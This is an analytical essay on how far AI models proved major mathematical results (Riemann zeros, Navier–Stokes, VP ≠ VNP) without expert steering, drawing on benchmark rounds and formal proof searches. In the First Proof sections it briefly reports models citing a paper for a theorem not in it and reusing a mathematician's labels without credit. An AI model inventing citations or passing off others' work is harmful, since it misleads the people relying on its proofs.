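Sumner's message the next morning, "Push it to ⅔", looks most like expert direction, but Claude had already named that target. A few minutes earlier, Sumner had asked Claude to guess what he would request next. Claude guessed that he would want two thirds, then all the zeros, then the full hypothesis, and explained that only the first was a sensible next step. Two thirds was the right target, and a number theorist would have known it as Montgomery's constant.

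The coordinator did the job that an expert does in a directed run, and it was wrong about the method both times. It told the first subagent to bound the number of zeros off the line by counting negative eigenvalues. After fifty minutes, the subagent concluded that this count was zero in every range it could compute, and so was uninformative. An hour and a half later, it counted the positive eigenvalues instead. To reach two thirds, the coordinator recommended calculating more complicated averages over the primes, but the second subagent, which received no messages from Sumner, found the matrix inequality instead.

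Anthropic's post is therefore close to right in saying that Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model. The run wasn't strictly unaided, because he supplied mathematical ideas, but he isn't a trained mathematician and his ideas led nowhere, so it doesn't count as expert direction. Claude writes that he "guided the investigation" and calls him the paper's human co-author "in every meaningful sense", which seems too generous if it refers to the mathematics.

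His persistence may have mattered, because Claude began by explaining why there was nothing worth resuming and might have stopped there if nobody had insisted. A timer that typed "keep going" every few hours could have supplied much of the same push, though nobody has reported trying one. Anthropic notes that a prompt with similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, so it is also unclear whether that result, one of Alpöge's, needed encouragement from a person.

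The documentation is unusually good for an AI result, but it all comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude. Claude wrote the history and the annotations, and Anthropic published only some of the exchanges with Sumner, although it offers the full transcript on request. The model's private reasoning is also missing, including that from a 91-minute gap before the second subagent's first experiments. Anthropic doesn't name the model version or say how many other employees gave Claude a famous problem and got nothing publishable.

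It does give the amount of output, 31 million tokens over the two sessions, which in ordinary English would be about forty times the length of *War and Peace*. Whatever he typed, a mathematician who worked with Claude for an afternoon would use far less compute than Sumner did.

The theorem is secure. When Claude's subagents refereed one another's work, one of them gave the two-thirds claim only about a 40% chance of being right. Alpöge and Ralph Furman then studied the argument, and the Claude paper's revised version credits them with an independent re-derivation. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined it, and Eric Easley of Anthropic worked with Claude on a Lean proof. According to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, the number theorist Youness Lamzouri has since confirmed the result by a more intuitive approach and gone further. All of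 them got involved after Claude had the argument, so their work doesn't count as expert direction.

### August against November

Claude fell short of proving the whole hypothesis with Sumner, then proved it with Alpöge three months later. The difference may not be due to Alpöge, because a great deal else changed between the two projects. Neither theorem is in doubt, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check of the November code that found no errors.

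| | August: 67.2% of the zeros | November: the full hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Sumner, not a mathematician | Alpöge, a mathematician |
| Mathematical input during the work | Three ideas that failed, and a target Claude had already named | Two ideas to combine, and the setting in which to combine them |
| Model | Unreleased research version of Claude | Unreleased version of Claude, possibly a stronger one |
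| Time | Two sessions, the second lasting 54 hours | 41 days |
| Compute | 31 million output tokens | Undisclosed |
| Recent outside work | Papers on Montgomery's method from 2022 to 2026 | Also OpenAI's results of 6 October |

The second project lasted about 18 times as long as Sumner's second session, although Claude may not have been running throughout. It almost certainly also used more computing power. If Claude wrote all 17 million lines of Lean at ten tokens a line, that alone would take 170 million tokens, more than five times the August total, though ordinary software may have generated some of the code.

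The outside ideas matter at least as much. OpenAI had not yet announced its Stepanov determinant in August, so no expert outside the company could have pointed Claude to it. Given OpenAI's October papers, Claude might have made the connection even with someone like Sumner prompting it.

The two projects also took different routes, so Alpöge did not simply carry Sumner's project further. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that "there is no pathway" from approaches like the August one to the hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would leave room for exceptions, because the percentage is a limit. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are not perfect squares, even though some are.

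This slightly supports the steering argument, because Claude chose its own directions in August and ended up on a route that could not reach the goal. But that was one attempt, with less time and without the October results, so we can't infer what the November model would have done alone or estimate, even roughly, how much Alpöge helped.

It isn't clear how to score the August run. Sumner asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and while Claude was working on two thirds he reminded it that he still wanted one. The run failed to produce that proof, and it looks like a success only because Claude found something else worth publishing. A fair comparison would have to give directed runs the same credit for by-products.

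### An amateur, and two results from inside the companies

In the spring of 2026, Liam Price solved a 60-year-old problem of Erdős with a ChatGPT Pro subscription, as the science writer Ananyo Bhattacharya recounts in *The Spectator*. Unlike Sumner, he had no access to an unreleased model or a company's computers. Price was 23 and had no advanced mathematical training, yet experts thought the method looked new.

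Many people have access to the same product, so Price's success may be one among thousands of attempts. The success rate would then be very low, but Price would still be an amateur. The more serious doubt is whether his prompts steered the model. An amateur can ask a model to justify a suspicious step or try something else, and over a long conversation such requests may steer it quite effectively. The evidence that the model found the route itself would be much stronger if the log contained one prompt than if it contained forty.

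In May, OpenAI's internal model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A 100 by 100 square grid with neighbours 1 apart has 19,800 such pairs, almost two per point. Erdős found arrangements with somewhat more, but he conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power greater than 1, such as *n*^1.01. The disproof means that for some such power, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more pairs than that power of *n*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026).

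Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, credits the unit distance result to "an OpenAI model" but the Jacobian counterexample to "Anthropic's Alpöge", although he also used a model. She gives no prompt, message count or compute budget for either. She also writes that in such projects the human mathematician "frames the question and steers", so a report that names only a model may be leaving out the people who worked with it. The unit distance result would be strong evidence against the steering argument if OpenAI's mathematicians only stated the problem, and weaker evidence if they also sorted through the model's approaches.

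The invariant subspace problem raises the same difficulty. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. Every square matrix of complex numbers has an eigenvector, so it maps at least one line into itself. In infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have no eigenvector. For example, the operator that turns (*a*, *b*, *c*, …) into (0, *a*, *b*, …) has none, but the sequences that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace. For decades mathematicians asked whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space.

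On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper with a counterexample, signed by Claude. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The signature doesn't show that Claude worked without help, because Claude was also the only named author of the August paper, and we know about Sumner's three ideas and his target only because Anthropic published that paper's history. Without a similar record for the counterexample, we can't tell whether the internal model worked from a single prompt or from a mathematician's outline.

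### When two laboratories prove the same theorem

Quanta Magazine explains that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released about four hours apart, both concern the permanent of a matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20 × 20 matrix, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products. Row operations give the determinant in a few thousand steps, but they don't work for the permanent. Both proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, by any method, grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

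Lean checked both proofs. According to 张 (2026), in the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Neither 张 nor Quanta Magazine names a mathematician who chose the approach or gives any prompts, the number of messages or the compute budget.

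The companies had tied once before. On 26 October both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The hypothesis implies that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Novaknown points out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced.

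Two such ties make it still less likely that the results depended on one person's rare skill at directing a model. They are much weaker evidence against a role for expert direction in general, because both companies may have had capable mathematicians at work, and people who have read the same papers tend to suggest similar approaches.

The four-hour gap is also less remarkable than it seems. The companies were competing for the same prizes, and many experts saw VP versus VNP as a step towards the million-dollar P versus NP problem. OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks and published it on seeing Anthropic's. A company that finishes a month late has little reason to announce its result, so the public mostly hears about results that arrive close together. OpenAI's model probably did not work from Anthropic's paper, because the proofs differ at key steps, but four hours could have been enough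 time to do so, since Claude found the one-half argument about zeta zeros in less.

Shared prior work is a more serious alternative explanation. People made simultaneous discoveries long before AI, often because earlier results had put the answer within reach of several of them. If recent papers had left only one step in proving VP ≠ VNP, two fairly ordinary models could both have found it, and two fairly ordinary experts could both have suggested it. The tie would then be weaker evidence of the models' strength. It still wouldn't support the idea that success depended on one person's exceptional skill, because an easier last step takes less skill.

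Some evidence suggests the last step wasn't easy. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher whom 张 quotes from *New Scientist*, thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. But both companies may have had access to the same newer material, because OpenAI had released hundreds of manuscripts in October that Anthropic's staff and models could read. If both proofs take their hardest step from the same recent paper, the tie is mostly due to that paper. If they use different lemmas and older results for that step, the models or the people directing them deserve more of the credit, and only the prompts could show which.

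## Can experts' ideas enter a run that no expert steers?

Experts may contribute much to a run that even a complete set of prompts doesn't show. They may have picked a problem that recent work had made feasible, worded it in a way that suggests a proof, or written the scaffold's instructions. The model may read their papers during the run, and its training data may include their work.

An expert's ideas can enter a run through the wording of the problem alone. If Ruth asks a model which numbers are sums of two or more consecutive positive integers, it has to find the answer and then prove it. If she instead asks for a proof that these are exactly the numbers with an odd divisor greater than 1, she gives away the answer and most of the method for proving it, though both runs count as unaided.

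OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 raises all these possibilities. The company said that a group of about 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, partly using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. He publicly questioned where OpenAI's result had come from.

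### What OpenAI's staff chose

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. Mathematicians call this blowup. Viscosity, the friction within the fluid, tends to smooth the motion. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity.

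In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on them. Statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, say that some flow breaks down. OpenAI's agents proved C and D.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumours on 1 September that two of the Clay problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others. This split didn't tell the agents which answer was right. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The staff also set some "easier" problems, including blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, which nearly 100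 agents solved in about 50 hours.

After seeing the Euler proof, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Clay problems and gave those agents the proof. At most about 38 of the 88 hours remained by then. The staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group for follow-up prompts, and the group that solved the problem received this kind of guidance.

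So the run wasn't unaided, because people chose which result the agents should build on. If a trained mathematician made that choice, it was expert direction. But the agents had produced the Euler proof themselves, and a simple rule could have replaced the decision: when an easier version of a problem is solved, show the proof to the agents working on the harder one. Following that rule requires no knowledge of fluids, so the episode gives little reason to think the system couldn't have made the choice itself.

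The use of Codex is harder to classify. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, or eight or nine a second, so nobody could have read them all as they arrived. Codex chose the ideas if the staff asked it in general terms for the best ones, but a person chose the route if the staff told it to look for ideas about outside forces. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, which leaves open who chose among those results.

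General advice from staff mathematicians may matter less than one would expect. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) concedes that language models can now find such proofs without his group's insights. But the models have learned from many proofs that people wrote, so they may have picked up people's habits without anyone spelling them out.

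The paper's title page doesn't show who contributed what. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models collaborated on it. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a commentary signed "A worried Belgian researcher", objects that a company's name in the author line hides who supplied the strategy. Buckmaster says that OpenAI at first told him it had given the model only the problem statement, and that the team's larger role emerged only during the call.

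### The research programme behind the proof

Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the model's Euler proof used totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Howlett also reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The Euler proof that the staff passed on may therefore not have been the main source of the winning idea, and a published research programme is a more likely source.

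For about a decade, most work on these problems relied on computers. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. They later proved, by accounting for every possible numerical error, that the Euler equations blow up there. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a very different approach, which did not use computers, in his 2021 doctoral dissertation. By 2023 he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with an outside force. Their force was rough, but the Clay problem requires a smooth one.

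The two build a solution in layers, a strategy Tao (2026) explains in a Mastodon post. Each new layer is a small, localised ripple on top of a slower flow. The slower flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the slower flow. Just before the blowup, the ripple takes over and can amplify the next, finer ripple.

The Boussinesq equations describe a fluid whose temperature affects its weight. The construction in Alpöge and Buckmaster's paper *Blowup for the Boussinesq equations with smooth forcing* starts with cold, heavy fluid above warm, light fluid. If some warm fluid moves up a little, colder fluid surrounds it and buoyancy pushes it up further. This instability amplifies the layers.

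The force may not be smooth, because infinitely many smooth pieces can have a rough sum. Suppose piece *n* is a wave of height 1/2^*n* and frequency 4^*n*. The heights add up to a finite total, but the steepest slope of piece *n* is 4^*n*/2^*n* = 2^*n*. The tenth piece already has slopes of about 1,000, and the full sum is too jagged to have a slope at all. With heights of 1/2^(*n*²), the sum would be smooth, because the heights would shrink faster than any power of the frequency grows. In the fluid problem, though, nobody can just choose smaller heights, because the force has to cancel the error each layer leaves in the equations.

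Buckmaster and Alpöge began using this approach about a year before the announcement, according to Scientific American. By August they had a smooth force for the Euler equations, and OpenAI's agents then found one for Navier–Stokes. Both teams relied heavily on the earlier work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

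A run still counts as unaided if the model reads published papers. Mathematicians build on other people's papers too, and they are expected to cite them. Scientific American reports that language models often repeat human ideas without attribution, but Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that OpenAI's paper places its construction in a line of research that includes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. In a comparison between a model alone and a model with an expert, both sides could read the same papers, so the papers wouldn't explain a difference between them. They do affect how the achievement should be described, because OpenAI's system finished a programme that two people had spent years developing and did not invent one.

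The state of the field also made this a good problem to try. On 3 September, five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that a primarily AI-generated solution was an "increasingly realistic scenario". *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) describes blowup with an outside force as widely expected by then. OpenAI didn't need to know this in advance, because it tried every open Clay problem and then moved its agents to the one where they were making progress. This is a sensible way to find a solvable problem, but a success found this way is a poor basis for estimating how often the system would solve a problem of this kind.

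### The dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's work

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe in *After Math* how the announcement started a debate over credit and over what humans and machines each contributed. The order of events explains much of the suspicion.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain Euler blowup with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
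| 28 August | | Begins training the new model |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumours and launches its agents |
| 5 September | | Agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Hear of OpenAI's result | Completes the Lean check and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Publish three related results, including Euler | |
| 8 September | | Publishes the Navier–Stokes proof |

OpenAI says it contacted the pair because the rumour led it to believe they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority, and it has since recognised their priority on Euler with an outside force. Buckmaster remembers the conversations very differently. He alleges that Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge works for Anthropic (Mills 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

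Buckmaster's main argument is that hardly anyone else he knew of was trying to solve the problem with a smooth outside force. He doubts that a model given only the problem statement would settle on that approach within days, so he asks whether OpenAI learned of it from his and Alpöge's work.

OpenAI's agents may have found the approach without copying it. Versions C and D permit an outside force, so anyone could get the idea of using one from Clay's own wording. OpenAI had agents on those versions, encouraged them to try diverse approaches and let them read the internet, where Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were available. With thousands of agents, it isn't surprising that some tried an approach few people had taken. The similarity between the teams' methods is also weak evidence of copying, since both teams drew on the same papers. An unusual lemma in OpenAI's proof that existed only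 in the pair's drafts would be much stronger evidence.

Even a leak as short as Ruth's hint, "look at odd divisors", could still have mattered. If someone had told OpenAI's staff that the pair's method used a smooth outside force, the staff would have known which groups deserved more agents. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. The denial doesn't cover what the researchers had heard about the work, and OpenAI doesn't say when it came to believe that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. If the researchers already believed this when they moved the agents, the rumour may have influenced that decision along with the Euler proof.

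The other suspicion is that the experts' ideas reached the model through training. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI says that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, and Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." But in its first account, OpenAI conceded that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely.

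Five days later Popular AI attributed that concession to OpenAI's "initial account", so the company may have since changed its wording. New wording wouldn't settle the matter without evidence about the training data. Popular AI adds that no evidence proves the pair's private work trained the model, and that Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether it did.

The dates don't rule it out, because the new model's training began six days after the pair verified their Euler proof. The type of account also matters, because OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default but may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out.

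De-identification removes names and other personal details from a conversation, but it offers little protection here because a lemma is just as useful without its author's name. If the pair's drafts taught the model how to make the force smooth, the run depended on unpublished expert direction even if nobody typed a hint. But if their sessions were a tiny part of a large collection that made the model slightly better at writing proofs, their effect was more like a textbook's. The phrase "helped improve our models" could describe either case.

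On 11 September, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medallists published a joint declaration on mathematics and AI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that it describes a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics. Its main argument is that solving problems serves the larger aim of conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing answers could damage the field. Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it because he didn't want to suggest that mathematicians who care most about solving problems, himself included, are wrong to do so. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models and free use of others, but has never paid him.

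That argument would hold even if OpenAI had never heard of Buckmaster, so the number of medallists who signed the letter isn't evidence about the pair's drafts. But the letter gives a reason to care where the ideas came from. If the point of a proof is what people learn from it, they need to know which idea made it work and where to read more about it.

### Records that would settle the dispute

The first place to look for experts' ideas is the prompts, all of which OpenAI says it offered to show the pair. A useful record would include the time of each prompt, the instructions staff gave to Codex and the summaries Codex wrote. Readers could then check whether anyone mentioned an outside force, other than in the wording of versions C and D, before the agents took up the idea.

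The logs of the successful group should record when the layered construction first appeared and what the agents had just read. If an agent opened one of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers and proposed the construction an hour later, the published work would be enough to explain the idea. If the idea first appeared in a prompt from the staff, someone would have to explain how the staff got it. Replaying the run without that prompt could then help show how much the prompt mattered.

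An outside reviewer investigating the rumour would need the staff's messages from 1 to 5 September, which would show what they had heard about the pair's method, when they heard it, and why they moved the agents to Navier–Stokes. The reviewer couldn't learn this from the prompts, because a person who has heard a hint can act on it just by deciding which group gets more computing power.

Answering the training question would require different records. OpenAI could state which kind of account the pair used, whether it was set to allow training, and whether any of their sessions entered the data for the new model or its predecessors. Searching for Buckmaster's name would be useless after de-identification, so a reviewer would have to search for distinctive formulas and lemmas from the drafts. That search could still miss material that another model had paraphrased before training.

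The reviewer would also need dated copies of the drafts, since no one can tell from OpenAI's logs which ideas Buckmaster and Alpöge had before 1 September. Work finished later is much less useful. In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed a readable proof of Euler blowup without an outside force, written by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu with heavy AI assistance. By then OpenAI had announced the same result, so its work could have influenced theirs.

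## How often do models solve research problems when no one helps?

Few people publish failed runs, so even if better records settled who found a particular proof, they wouldn't show how often models fail. Measuring a success rate requires fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting every attempt. Several groups did this in 2026 and found success rates from 0% to 90% for unaided runs, depending on the problems, the model, the scaffold and the money spent.

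### First Proof

The first round of First Proof fell short of that standard. In February the organisers posted ten unpublished questions and gave anyone with an AI system a week to answer them. Scientific American reports that the rules barred human mathematical input, but Nature notes that the organisers could not independently check this. According to Liu, an internal OpenAI model produced about five correct solutions, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia.

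OpenAI's account suggests that its five out of ten isn't a success rate for single unaided runs. OpenAI staff set up a back-and-forth between the model and ChatGPT to check and format the proofs. For some problems, they used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts to submit. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

Other entries were harder still to interpret. Several seemed to come from weeklong dialogues between a person and a model, which mathematicians then checked. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, asked, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" A finished proof doesn't show who thought of the key lemma, so without a full transcript the organisers couldn't tell whether the person had only encouraged the model or had given it the whole route to the proof. They also had no formal grading, and the Harvard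 Mathematics Department reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

The organisers ran the second round themselves, in late May and early June. Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only models that any member of the public could use, or scaffolds that called such models. Each team had to let the organisers publish its code, logs and output. A system received all ten problems at once and could use any number of tokens within the 24-hour limit. OpenAI supplied the prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which asked for a complete and rigorous proof and told the model to work very hard. The prompt was the same for every problem and contained no mathematics.

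The contributors had proofs of at most eight pages and had promised not to discuss the problems with any AI system that kept their data. They also tried candidate problems on several strong models with a 30-minute limit. The organisers dropped two candidates after these trials because a model had reduced one to a known result and found a reference that quickly settled the other. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten problems. This filtering makes the test harder than a random sample of the lemmas mathematicians need in their work.

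About 30 experts then refereed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and wouldn't need to see the correction.

| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
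| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because server errors at OpenAI left it with no answer to problem 6. The organisers think it would plausibly have passed that problem too. The Momus team says timeouts or similar faults corrupted at least four of the system's calls, so its score may understate what it can do.

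Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom worked on the UCLA system, point out that no single system scored 70%, and the best solved six. The results still beat some expectations. In February, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he expected public models to produce two or three clearly correct solutions in the first round. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a public model, produced five passing solutions in the second round, although those problems were different and had longer proofs.

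UCLA's scaffold passed the same five problems as plain ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that used the same main model, passed two that ChatGPT failed. One of them was about the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed heat equation. It had taken its contributors four to five weeks, and they wrote that it had required the right mix of people. ChatGPT's proof relied on a misquoted theorem. ProofCouncil found an argument unlike the human one, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. So a scaffold can replace some of the help a person might give, but an expensive one doesn't always do so. Each system ran only once, so luck may explain a difference of one or two problems.

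The time people spent on a problem did not reliably predict whether a model could solve it. Problem 6, on lattices built from trees, took two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Larry Guth spent perhaps two weeks, at a third of his working time, on problem 4, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, but no system came close to solving it. ChatGPT cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that isn't in it and that was almost exactly what ChatGPT had been asked to prove.

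Published work helped the systems a great deal. Richard Schwartz spent about four years, on and off, proving how short a paper Möbius band can be. For First Proof he posed a variant that couldn't be solved simply by quoting his theorem. Three systems passed by adapting his published proof to the variant, and ProofCouncil reused his labels without citing him. The runs were unaided by any reasonable definition, but the problem would have been much harder if Schwartz hadn't already published his proof.

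The third round, in October, again gave each system one attempt and 24 hours. The contributors' own proofs could now be up to twelve pages long. An incorrect solution could lose points, because someone has to read it, while a blank answer scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three, and Humanize, which runs on an open-weight model, none. Siege, an add-on for Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems blank, so it solved three of the five it answered.

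Nine out of ten is the highest unaided rate in any of these studies. The problems and the scoring had both changed since June, so ProofCouncil's three-problem gain doesn't show that it improved by that much. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two rounds for the same reason.

### Formal proof search

First Proof used problems that somebody had already solved. Unsolved problems have no human proof to compare with, and refereeing hundreds of attempts would take a great deal of expert time. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, avoided most of the refereeing by having Google DeepMind's agents write their proofs in Lean.

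AlphaProof Nexus starts from a Lean file that states a problem and has a placeholder for the proof. In the basic agent, separate copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro edit the file, read Lean's error messages and try again, without sharing anything. The full agent can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, a program trained to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean. It keeps a shared pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks so that later attempts can start from promising ones.

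The full agent ran on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and Google staff had written in Lean by then. It worked autonomously and stopped on a problem if it had no proof after 3,000 rounds. It proved 9 of the 353, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures, or 9%, from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database in which contributors often record patterns they've noticed but can't prove.

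Erdős problem 125, one of the nine, concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …) and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question, open since 1996, was whether such sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N*, once *N* is large. The agent proved that they don't, because the share is as close to zero as you like for some large values of *N*.

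Lean could check that proof but not whether it answered the right question. The original wording used only the word "density", which can mean several things, and the agent first solved the problem using one of those meanings. Experts then changed the statement to the intended meaning, and the agent solved the corrected version. According to Aarhus University, Gergely Bérczi, the first research mathematician to work with the system, chose suitable problems before the runs and afterwards validated solutions and helped to write readable versions.

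Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine statements belong to seven Erdős problems. Four are unambiguously resolved, and the website that tracks Erdős problems now marks a fifth as solved. The other two remain open because the agent proved only some parts or a variant.

The cost of "a few hundred dollars" covers only the successes. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the whole search would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved statement.

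#### How much the scaffold contributed

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the nine solved statements to simpler versions of the agent, and the basic version solved all nine. The full agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the basic one on two of the harder problems, including problem 125, but it cost more on most of the others. Its extra components seem to have saved money only on hard problems.

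The language model mattered much more. With smaller Gemini models in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems, and AlphaProof by itself also solved none. For these problems, a simple loop with a good model and a proof checker was enough, which weakens the argument that the results are explained by the expertise of people who designed an elaborate scaffold.

The comparison has the same flaw as the one between Aletheia and Deep Think, since it covers only problems the stronger system had already solved. Nobody knows how the basic agent would have done on the other 344.

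*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) later tested simple agents on the same 492 OEIS conjectures. It gave ordinary language models a command line, a text editor, a budget counter and up to $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost per success. The simpler scaffold may not be the reason, since Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Adamczewski also tried a more complex agent with subagents and memory, and a version with access to 476,000 mathematics papers, and neither resolved more conjectures.

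More spending did raise success rates, by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase, with no clear levelling off. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random 100 of the conjectures with $200 for each. Within about three months, the reported rate on conjectures from one set rose from 9% to 30%, and then to 44% with more money, without a mathematician directing any of the runs.

These conjectures are mostly obscure. The database lists no references or links for the sequences behind 47% of them. A typical one, from 2025, concerns the remainders left when 1², 2², …, *n*² are divided by *n*. For *n* = 7, the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14. The conjecture was that the total never exceeds (*n*² − 1)/2, which is 24 here. Claude Fable 5 proved it for $86. A number theorist might have proved it years ago had anyone asked, so 44% is a poor guide to how models do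 on problems that experts have tried and failed to solve.

### Sorting Aletheia's answers

Without Lean, people have to do much more of the sorting. Tony Feng and 23 co-authors ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). An AI verifier narrowed down the answers, and human experts judged the rest for correctness and novelty. This left 13 problems that Aletheia had really addressed. For eight of them, it had found a solution already in the literature. The other five solutions seemed new, though Liu, writing in November, counts four.

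Depending on what one counts, Aletheia's rate was 1.9%, 0.7% or 0.6%. These figures only approximate a success rate. If the AI verifier rejected a correct proof, the proof counted as a failure without an expert seeing it. The 700 problems also weren't all open, as the eight old solutions show.

The experts put more effort into finding out whether somebody had already published a solution, perhaps decades ago and in different notation, than into checking the proofs. They also had to discard the many technically correct answers that didn't address the question Erdős intended. None of this is expert direction, since the model had already finished, but without it Google wouldn't have known which of the model's plausible answers had any value.

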